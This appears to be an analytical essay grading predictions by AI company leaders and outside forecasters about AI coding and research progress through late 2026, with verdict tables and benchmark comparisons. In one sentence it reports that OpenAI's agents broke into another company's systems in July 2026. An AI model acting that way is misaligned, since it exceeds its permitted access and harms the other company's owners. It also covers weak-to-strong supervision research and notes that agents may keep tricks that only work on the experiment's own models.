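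Credit for that proof is disputed. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if Buckmaster is right and the most important idea came from a person, the prediction would probably still hold, because turning an approach into a complete proof of a problem this hard takes many smaller ideas.

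Altman's prediction was worded so loosely that it may have been true before he made it. In May 2025, Google DeepMind had announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 tables of numbers in fewer steps than any previous method. If that counts as a novel insight, the systems he predicted already existed. Altman presumably meant something more impressive, but he deserves little credit for a prediction worded this loosely.

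OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) was more specific. It expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The Navier–Stokes proof was a significant discovery and came well before 2028. The prediction clearly underestimated AI, which is rare among these predictions by insiders.

Mathematics is easier to score than most research, because a computer can check a proof. Pachocki said in March that OpenAI had used mathematics as a guide because it is much simpler to tell whether someone has solved a problem than whether a piece of software is good. Mathematics may also be easier for AI. An AI that finds proofs won't necessarily be as good at choosing experiments, whose results may take weeks and may still be unclear.

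### Anthropic's roadmap for Claude

Anthropic published its own three-stage timeline in February 2025, when it announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In it, Claude "assists" people with their current work in 2024, "collaborates" in 2025 by doing hours of independent, expert-level work, and "pioneers" in 2027 by finding breakthrough solutions to problems that would have taken teams years.

The 2025 stage came true on time only on a charitable reading. METR's longest time horizon had reached about five hours by January 2026, but agents still failed at half of the tasks of that length, which is also why Zuckerberg's prediction of a mid-level AI engineer didn't literally come true. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding problems was only about 26% in November 2025.

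By mid-2026 the literal reading had come true for software as well. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was about as good as a person's, and METR could no longer measure the longest tasks Claude could do. The roadmap didn't specify which kinds of expert, though, and there is much less evidence about other professions.

The 2027 stage is still open, but there are already candidates for it. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but few people would call it a breakthrough because it consisted of many small repairs. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by Claude agents is a stronger candidate, although mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true.

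A scorer will have to decide in advance what "breakthrough" means and whether Claude has to find the solution by itself. Otherwise the stage will be almost impossible to fail, because by the end of 2027 Anthropic will surely have some result it can call a breakthrough.

### OpenAI's automated alignment researcher

The oldest of these goals dates from July 2023, when OpenAI announced its Superalignment team. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. They planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" first and then run it on a huge scale. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

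The four years were for completing the research, though people sometimes attach them to the automated researcher, which would have needed to arrive earlier to have time to do that research. The deadline is July 2027, so the prediction is still open, but OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. One of them, Leike, went to Anthropic.

In April 2026 Anthropic published the result closest to what the Superalignment team had hoped for. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem that the team had also worked on, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are.

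The experiment has a natural scale. The bottom is how well the weak model does on its own, and the top is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. A method for supervising the strong model with the weak one should land somewhere in between:

share of the gap closed = (result − bottom) ÷ (top − bottom)

For example, if the weak model scores 60 and the strong one can reach 80, a method that scores 70 closes half of the gap. Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and closed 23% of the gap. The agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses, shared their findings with one another, and closed 97%.

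However, the agents worked for a total of 800 hours, while two people working a normal week would have put in about 80. Nobody knows how far the two people would have got with ten times as long. The computing for the agents cost about $18,000, or $22.50 for each hour of an agent's work.

Anthropic also cautions that the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells, and that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Both caveats matter for the Superalignment team's goal. When a score rises with every improvement, agents can try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever works, including tricks that work only on the models in the experiment. Much alignment research has no such score, because the hard part is finding out whether a model that appears to behave well really does.

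So the agents did better than people at one well-specified alignment problem, which is far short of being a human-level alignment researcher. OpenAI looks unlikely to meet Superalignment's larger goal by the July 2027 deadline. It wrote in September 2026 that it didn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. Its new target date for an automated AI researcher, which it says could also work on alignment, is eight months after that deadline.

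### The target for March 2028

OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" toward the automated researcher, which Pachocki described in October 2025 as a system that could complete larger research projects on its own. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the work would include forming hypotheses, running experiments and writing up the results. Kahn adds that the system could set its own research questions.

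OpenAI's data show the least change in that last ability, since high-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents did in August. OpenAI also hasn't stated a success rate for the target, so it could lead to the same argument as the intern target. The company has 15 months left to publish a test.

OpenAI might also miss the date on purpose. In July 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. On the day of the intern announcement, Pachocki published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, in which he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, Kahn reports. If OpenAI slows down for safety and the researcher arrives in 2029, the verdict will be "met late", but the delay won't be evidence that Pachocki misjudged the technology.

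A pause doesn't necessarily delay research by its full length, either. In the training work OpenAI analyzed, computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week when the company restricted work on its Astra model in August. Researchers moved to other models, and that shift offset about 85% of the drop.

| Prediction | Due | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's intern, charitably: completes some tasks of a few days under direction | September 2026 | Met on time |
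| OpenAI's intern, literally: researchers can rely on it as on a human intern | September 2026 | Not scorable |
| Altman: systems that find novel insights | End of 2026 | Met on time |
| Anthropic, charitably: Claude does hours of software work, half the time successfully | End of 2025 | Met on time |
| Anthropic, literally: Claude does hours of software work as well as an expert | End of 2025 | Met late |
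| Anthropic: Claude finds breakthroughs | End of 2027 | Still open |
| OpenAI: main alignment problems solved, using an automated researcher | July 2027 | Still open |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Still open |

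## How insiders' predictions compare with those of outside forecasters

The table below covers 24 public predictions that insiders made about coding and AI research between October 2022 and February 2026, with verdicts as of December 2026. It leaves out claims that appeared only in headlines or video descriptions, and it measures any delay from the latest date the speaker allowed.

| Prediction | Made | Hedge | Deadline | Literal reading | Charitable reading | Months late |
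|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dohmke: 80% of Copilot users' code | October 2022 | "up to" | 2027 | Still open | Still open | – |
| Mostaque: no programmers | By April 2023 | None | Spring 2028 | Still open | Still open | – |
| OpenAI: main alignment problems solved | July 2023 | A goal | July 2027 | Still open | Still open | – |
| Dohmke: 80% of code "by Copilot" | By July 2023 | None | None | Not scorable | Not scorable | – |
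| Cognition: Devin is an AI software engineer | March 2024 | None | March 2024 | Not scorable | Met late | About 20 |
| Garman: most developers not coding | June 2024 | "possible" | About June 2026 | Not scorable | Not scorable | – |
| Altman: agents join the workforce | January 2025 | "may" | End of 2025 | Not scorable | Met on time | – |
| Zuckerberg: AI mid-level engineer | January 2025 | "probably" | End of 2025 | Met late | Met late | 2–5 |
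| Anthropic: hours of expert-level work | February 2025 | None | End of 2025 | Met late | Met on time | About 6 |
| Anthropic: breakthroughs | February 2025 | None | End of 2027 | Still open | Still open | – |
| Altman and Weil: best competitive programmer | Early 2025 | "maybe", "I think" | End of 2025 | Met late | Met on time | 7 |
| Amodei: 90% of code | March 2025 | "I think" | September 2025 | Not met | Met late | 8–12 |
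| Amodei: essentially all code | March 2025 | "may" | March 2026 | Not scorable | Not scorable | – |
| Weil: coding automated before 2027 | March 2025 | "surprised" if later | End of 2026 | Still open | Still open | – |
| Scott: 95% of code | March 2025 | None | About 2030 | Still open | Still open | – |
| Zuckerberg: half of Llama development | April 2025 | "maybe" | April 2026 | Not scorable | Not scorable | – |
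| Zuckerberg: most code for Llama research | April 2025 | "I would guess" | October 2026 | Not scorable | Not scorable | – |
| Altman: novel insights | June 2025 | "likely" | End of 2026 | Met on time | Met on time | – |
| Schrittwieser: eight-hour working days | 2025 | None | Mid-2026 | Not met | Met on time | – |
| OpenAI: research intern | October 2025 | "may totally fail" | September 2026 | Not scorable | Met on time | – |
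| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | October 2025 | "may be quite wrong" | March 2028 | Still open | Still open | – |
| OpenAI: very small discoveries | November 2025 | "we expect" | End of 2026 | Met on time | Met on time | – |
| Amodei: most or all software engineering | January 2026 | "might" | January 2027 | Still open | Still open | – |
| Cherny: no more "software engineers" | February 2026 | "could" | End of 2026 | Still open | Still open | – |

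Anthropic's Boris Cherny suggested that the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of 2026, according to Munis (2026). If this is read as a firm prediction, it will almost certainly turn out wrong, because Anthropic was still publishing its output per engineer in October.

Whether the prediction by Julian Schrittwieser, who works at Anthropic, came true depends on how reliably AI must complete a day's work. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks well over eight hours long half the time, but only one-hour tasks 80% of the time. By April the 80% figure had risen to about three hours, still far short of a working day.

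The delay for Devin is the roughest figure. It assumes that in November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, agents became able to do what Cognition had described. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, treats that month as the turning point for AI-assisted programming.

### What 24 verdicts can show

| Verdict | Literal reading | Charitable reading |
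|---|---|---|
| Met on time | 2 | 7 |
| Met late | 3 | 3 |
| Not met | 2 | 0 |
| Not scorable | 8 | 5 |
| Still open | 9 | 9 |

On a literal reading, seven of the insiders' predictions have a settled result, and two of those (29%) came true on time. On a charitable reading, ten have a settled result, and seven of those (70%) came true on time. Both literal successes were about discoveries, so none of the coding predictions came true on time when read literally.

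These percentages are very uncertain because there are so few cases. Two successes out of seven are consistent with a true rate of about 8% to 64%, and seven out of ten with a rate of about 40% to 89%.

The 24 predictions are also not fully independent. Fifteen came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and five of the deadlines fell between September and December 2025. If models as good as Opus 4.5 had arrived six months earlier, two or three of the predictions that came true late would probably have come true on time. So the predictions that failed as worded are close to a single piece of evidence that coding models improved several months later than their makers expected.

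Another scorer could reasonably disagree with some of these verdicts. AI Forecast Ledger, which has two AI models check its gradings, lists Altman's prediction about agents as an outright miss. The only settled forecast it lists as a success came from an outsider, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the AI companies who bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

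### A survey of forecasts for 2025

None of the 24 predictions came with a probability, and few used a measure that an outsider could check. Other forecasters used checkable measures more often. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about how far AI would progress that year, and Epoch AI later compared their answers with the results.

These forecasters were outsiders only in a loose sense. AI Digest recruited most of them through X and its newsletter, and 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

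One question was about SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked for errors, of the kind Cognition used to test Devin. The best score was 71.7% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, but the actual score was 80.9%, a rise of about 9 points instead of the predicted 16. Some forecasters had argued that companies would train their models to do well on this test. Epoch AI thought that was a good argument and was puzzled that the best score wasn't higher, especially since the many models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems.

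The survey also covered RE-Bench, which METR designed to measure how well AI does the engineering part of AI research. It has seven open-ended problems, such as making a piece of code run faster on an AI chip or improving a small language model. Each comes with working code, and the AI has to improve it as much as possible. To compare results across such different problems, METR puts them on a common scale. In its simplest form,

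score = (AI's result − starting result) ÷ (expert's result − starting result)

For example, if the original program takes 10 minutes, an expert's version takes 4 and the AI's version takes 3, the AI saves 7 minutes to the expert's 6 and scores 7 ÷ 6, or about 1.17. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the AI matched the expert. The final score is the average over all problems.

The best score at the end of 2024 was 0.61. The median forecast for a year later was 1.1, and the actual result was 1.13. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got that score on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

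An average above 1 doesn't mean AI could replace a research engineer at the end of 2025. RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, as Epoch AI points out, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. The forecasters were good at predicting benchmark scores, which are easier to predict than what AI will do in a job.

### The AI Futures Project grades itself

In April 2025 a research group called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first year with what happened. It expresses the result as a pace, where 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

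The overall pace was about 0.65. The group averaged by category so that computing power, the subject of 7 of the 15 predictions, wouldn't dominate. A plain average of all 15 gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84.

The scenario's largest coding miss was on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's central forecast. That was only 0.66 times the pace shown in the group's original graph, which contained an error and showed faster growth.

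The group also overestimated how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI software. In the scenario, AI makes this work 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. By February 2026, the group's estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario. Most of the shortfall came from the group lowering its estimate of how much AI had helped at the start.

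In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 0.7 and 0.9. Part of that rise may come from dropping old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which removed the SWE-bench miss. The group disclosed the change, but it shows that outside forecasters, like insiders, can change how they measure their predictions.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

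Ajeya Cotra, the METR forecaster whose January 2026 predictions soon proved too cautious, had come third in the AI Digest survey. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated AI's 2025 scores on almost every benchmark, including SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. Her median forecast for METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes.

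Cotra also put a 20% chance on a horizon under 15 hours and a 20% chance on one too long for METR to measure accurately, perhaps 40 hours or more. By May, METR could not reliably measure the longest horizons, so something close to her high-end outcome had arrived seven months early. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) reported that AI was reaching milestones in other areas, from video games to mathematics, 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

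Cotra gave a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2026. By her definition, this means the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. Google DeepMind's engineers still had to steer or contribute to most code changes in October, so this looks very unlikely to happen by the deadline. If it doesn't, she will lose only 0.15 bits under the log score.

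### Todd's comparison of leaders and superforecasters

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb was that when leaders said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18 months.

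The evidence on coding comes from LEAP, a forecasting panel that includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question was about the best AI score by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming problems. Todd forecast 23%, well above the average in all three groups, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters also expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt had arrived at the same three-hour figure by extending METR's trend.

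Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He had guessed that AI progress, which sped up in 2024, would partly slow down again. He had also thought about scores in percentage points instead of ratios. If progress multiplies low scores by a steady factor, a rise from 2% to 4% implies that 10% will become 20%, not 12%.

Todd's ranking of the groups is harder to check than his figures, because superforecasters gave numbers for benchmark scores while company leaders talked about jobs and shares of code. Scores can jump with a single new model, but jobs change only after companies reorganize their work around the model. Nobody seems to have asked the superforecasters when AI would write 90% of Anthropic's code, or asked Amodei about LiveCodeBench Pro. Todd had to judge for himself how far off the leaders' vague statements were.

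### The year mattered as well as the forecaster

| Forecast | Due | Forecast value | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| AI Digest survey: SWE-bench Verified | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| AI Digest survey: RE-Bench | End of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| Todd: LiveCodeBench Pro | End of 2026 | 23% | 53% a year early | Too low |
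| Most of LEAP: METR's 80% horizon | End of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April | Too low |
| Cotra: METR's 50% horizon | End of 2026 | 24 hours | Too long to measure by May | Probably too low |

The outside forecasts for 2025 were too high or about right, and those for 2026 were too low. Cotra's were too high for 2025 and too low for 2026. The insiders' record is similar. Most of their coding predictions that were wrong as worded had deadlines in 2025, while two of their predictions for 2026 came true on time, and OpenAI didn't expect significant discoveries until 2028.

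Insiders may look too optimistic and outsiders too cautious partly because we are comparing different years. The insiders' most famous deadlines fell just before coding models improved sharply, and many of the outsiders' worst errors were about the period just after. Timing can't explain the whole difference, because AI had already passed the LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts by the end of 2025.

### How often published predictions come true

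The insiders' success rate of 29% or 70% is hard to judge without a comparison. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year for the next twelve months and then grades them. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is therefore 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

The insiders did worse than the State of AI Report on a literal reading and better on a charitable one. The comparison slightly favors the insiders, because the State of AI Report makes its predictions easy to check by naming an event, a threshold and a deadline in each one. More than half of the insiders' predictions that are no longer open can't be scored literally, so those don't count toward their percentage.

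People who publish one-year predictions about AI often expect the right thing too soon, whether or not they work for an AI company. The State of AI Report finds that its own wrong predictions more often missed on timing than on direction. In 2023, for instance, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, which didn't happen until later.

The authors grade their own work and admit that readers should be suspicious of the partial hits. A hit rate also doesn't measure calibration. A forecaster can get 90% right by picking only safe predictions, or be well calibrated with only 20% right by picking long shots and saying they are unlikely.

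### The case for listening to insiders

Insiders usually see new models only shortly before outsiders do. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. A head start that short helps insiders predict the next month, but it can't explain much of any advantage they have in predicting the next year.

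Insiders' knowledge of company plans, such as how much computing power is on order and what researchers are working on, is probably more useful. When Pachocki announced OpenAI's research targets, he said the company currently planned and organized its work around the target dates. Unlike superforecasters, a company can move people and computing power to meet its targets, as OpenAI may have done with its AI research intern.

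Insiders also made smaller errors, at least compared with the outsiders who expected the slowest progress. The insiders' 2025 coding predictions that came true late were 2 to 12 months late. The average superforecaster expected AI to score below 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026, but AI passed that level more than a year earlier. A software team that planned around the insiders' dates would have prepared somewhat early rather than too late.

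### The case against

Insiders sell the product they make predictions about, so a prediction that AI will soon write most code also advertises that product. If a chief executive publicly predicts that AI will write 90% of the company's code, the prediction also gives employees a reason to use AI more, so the share can rise without the AI getting any better.

Insiders can also overestimate AI in good faith. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive. Greenblatt's estimate was 1.6 times, according to Todd, and the AI Futures Project had a similar figure. Todd calculates that a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity would make AI progress as a whole only about 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. If insiders overestimate what AI is already doing for them, they are likely to expect the next stage too soon.

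Insiders' stated confidence can change from one document to the next. Greenblatt compared three statements about when "powerful AI", meaning systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would arrive. Amodei wrote in an essay that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The company's blog post about that submission cited Amodei's essay but said "we expect" them in late 2026 or early 2027. A scorer could read these statements as anything from a 25% chance to well over 50%, and Greenblatt settled on about 50%.

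Selective reporting of predictions adds a further bias. Suppose 100 employees guess when AI will write 90% of their company's code. Their guesses are spread evenly from 2 to 34 months, and the average, 18 months, is exactly right. If journalists quote only the ten earliest guesses, readers see predictions of 2 to 5 months and conclude that insiders greatly exaggerate the pace of progress. Something like this may have happened with Anthropic. Greenblatt knew of nobody there except Amodei and Jack Clark, another founder, who expected powerful AI as soon as early 2027, though many of their colleagues' estimates were only somewhat later.

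This bias makes the record a poor guide to insiders in general. It is more useful for judging how much to trust the next famous prediction, because journalists pick out predictions of that kind.

### Direction, timing, scope and candor

Insiders were most reliable about the direction of change. They all predicted that AI would play a larger part in coding and research, and it did. Their 2023 predictions deserve more credit for this than their 2025 ones, because by 2025 most outside forecasters also expected rapid progress.

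Their timing was usually somewhat early on coding, by a few months to a year. On discoveries, OpenAI was too late.

Insiders' largest errors were about scope. Claude's share of Anthropic's code passed 90% within 18 months of Amodei's prediction, but AI's share of all code is still well below that. An insider sees how fast AI spreads in a company full of AI enthusiasts with almost unlimited access to it, and may assume that everyone else is close behind. Amodei's January 2026 prediction about software engineering may repeat the mistake. According to Fortune (2026), he noted that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote code, but he made the prediction about the whole industry.

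Insiders differed most in how candid they were after their deadlines passed. OpenAI published the definition it used to grade its AI research intern, along with data that made the success look less impressive. Amodei called his 90% prediction "absolutely true" and then weakened the claim when Benioff asked about it.

The outside forecasters were more open about their mistakes. The AI Futures Project pointed out the error in its graph, and Todd said that two of his forecasts had been much too slow. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor marks one of her predictions false because she had underestimated language models. Admitting mistakes is easier for outsiders because they are unlikely to lose customers or investors over a wrong benchmark forecast. But readers can correct for a forecaster's errors only if they know about them, so an insider who won't admit a miss also makes their next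 prediction less useful.

### Turning "three to six months" into a range

A reader who hears that something will happen in "three to six months" might want to correct the date using past delays. Four coding predictions from 2025 came true late on at least one reading:

| Prediction | Months allowed | Months taken | Taken ÷ allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg: AI mid-level engineer | 12 | 14–17 | 1.2–1.4 |
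| Anthropic: hours of expert-level work | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Altman: best competitive programmer | 11 | 18 | 1.6 |
| Amodei: 90% of Anthropic's code | 6 | 14–18 | 2.3–3.0 |

The simplest correction is to add the observed delays of 2 to 12 months, which turns a six-month deadline into 8 to 18 months. Multiplying the six months by the ratios in the last column instead gives about 7 to 18 months. Both ranges are close to Todd's 6 to 18 months.

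This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Amodei's own delay sets the top of both ranges. A fair test would correct his prediction using only the other three. Adding their delays to his prediction gives 8 to 13 months, and multiplying it by their ratios gives 7 to 10. By Anthropic's count, the actual time was 14 to 18 months, so both corrections would have been too small.

The two methods also give very different dates for longer forecasts. OpenAI allowed itself 29 months to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Adding 2 to 12 months gives a date between May 2028 and March 2029, while multiplying the 29 months gives one between September 2028 and January 2033. Four cases with deadlines of a year or less can't show which method is better.

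The length of the delays depends on how people measure success. Amodei's prediction was 8 to 12 months late by Anthropic's official figures. But Fortune reported that by January 2026, engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that AI wrote all their code. By those accounts, his prediction was arguably only about four months late.

The table also includes only predictions that eventually came true. It leaves out the prediction that AI would write 90% of all code, which still hasn't come true 15 months after the deadline, because the length of that delay isn't known yet. The correction can also make a forecast too late. Adding 2 to 12 months to OpenAI's intern target would have moved it to between November 2026 and September 2027, but on a charitable reading the company met the target on time. The correction will stop working if insiders learn from their misses and start giving later dates,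 or if progress speeds up again.

When insiders predict that something will happen at their own company within a year, expecting it up to a year late is still a better guess than expecting it on time or never. Allowing for an extra year doesn't work for predictions about the whole world, where insiders' errors have been larger and in some cases are still growing.

### Greenblatt's shorter deadlines

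In the late-2025 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt argued that a company with a bold long-term forecast should also predict events in the months before the forecast date, choosing ones that skeptics don't expect. The results would be better evidence than past delays, and each would move one side toward the other's view long before the final date.

Anthropic had published no such forecasts for 2026, so Greenblatt wrote some that he thought fitted its views. He took the AI 2027 scenario and compressed it to about 60% of its length:

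| Date | Engineers' productivity | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Engineering tasks of one day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Not given | All or nearly all research engineering |
| March 2027 | Not given | "Powerful AI" |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the first row, and gave powerful AI by early 2027 a chance of about 6%.

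Greenblatt also explained how to judge the results. The tasks should be a random sample of the company's real engineering work, so that nobody can pick the ones AI is good at. AI should be compared with a skilled engineer who is new to the task. Five times the productivity means that AI is worth as much to the company as having all its research engineers work five times as fast. If, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do what Anthropic described, the forecast has failed, and Greenblatt wants its supporters to say so. He published in advance how he would change his own forecasts depending on the result.

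The available data suggest that the length of tasks agents can complete is well behind this timeline. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents working alone completed only about 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By that measure they hadn't clearly reached the first row, although researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the sample wasn't random.

Predictions about productivity are harder to check because estimates of the gain differ. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated in spring 2026 would put the company ahead of the timeline's figure for June, while Greenblatt's figure of 1.6 would put it behind the one for March. Forecasters therefore also have to specify who will measure the gain.
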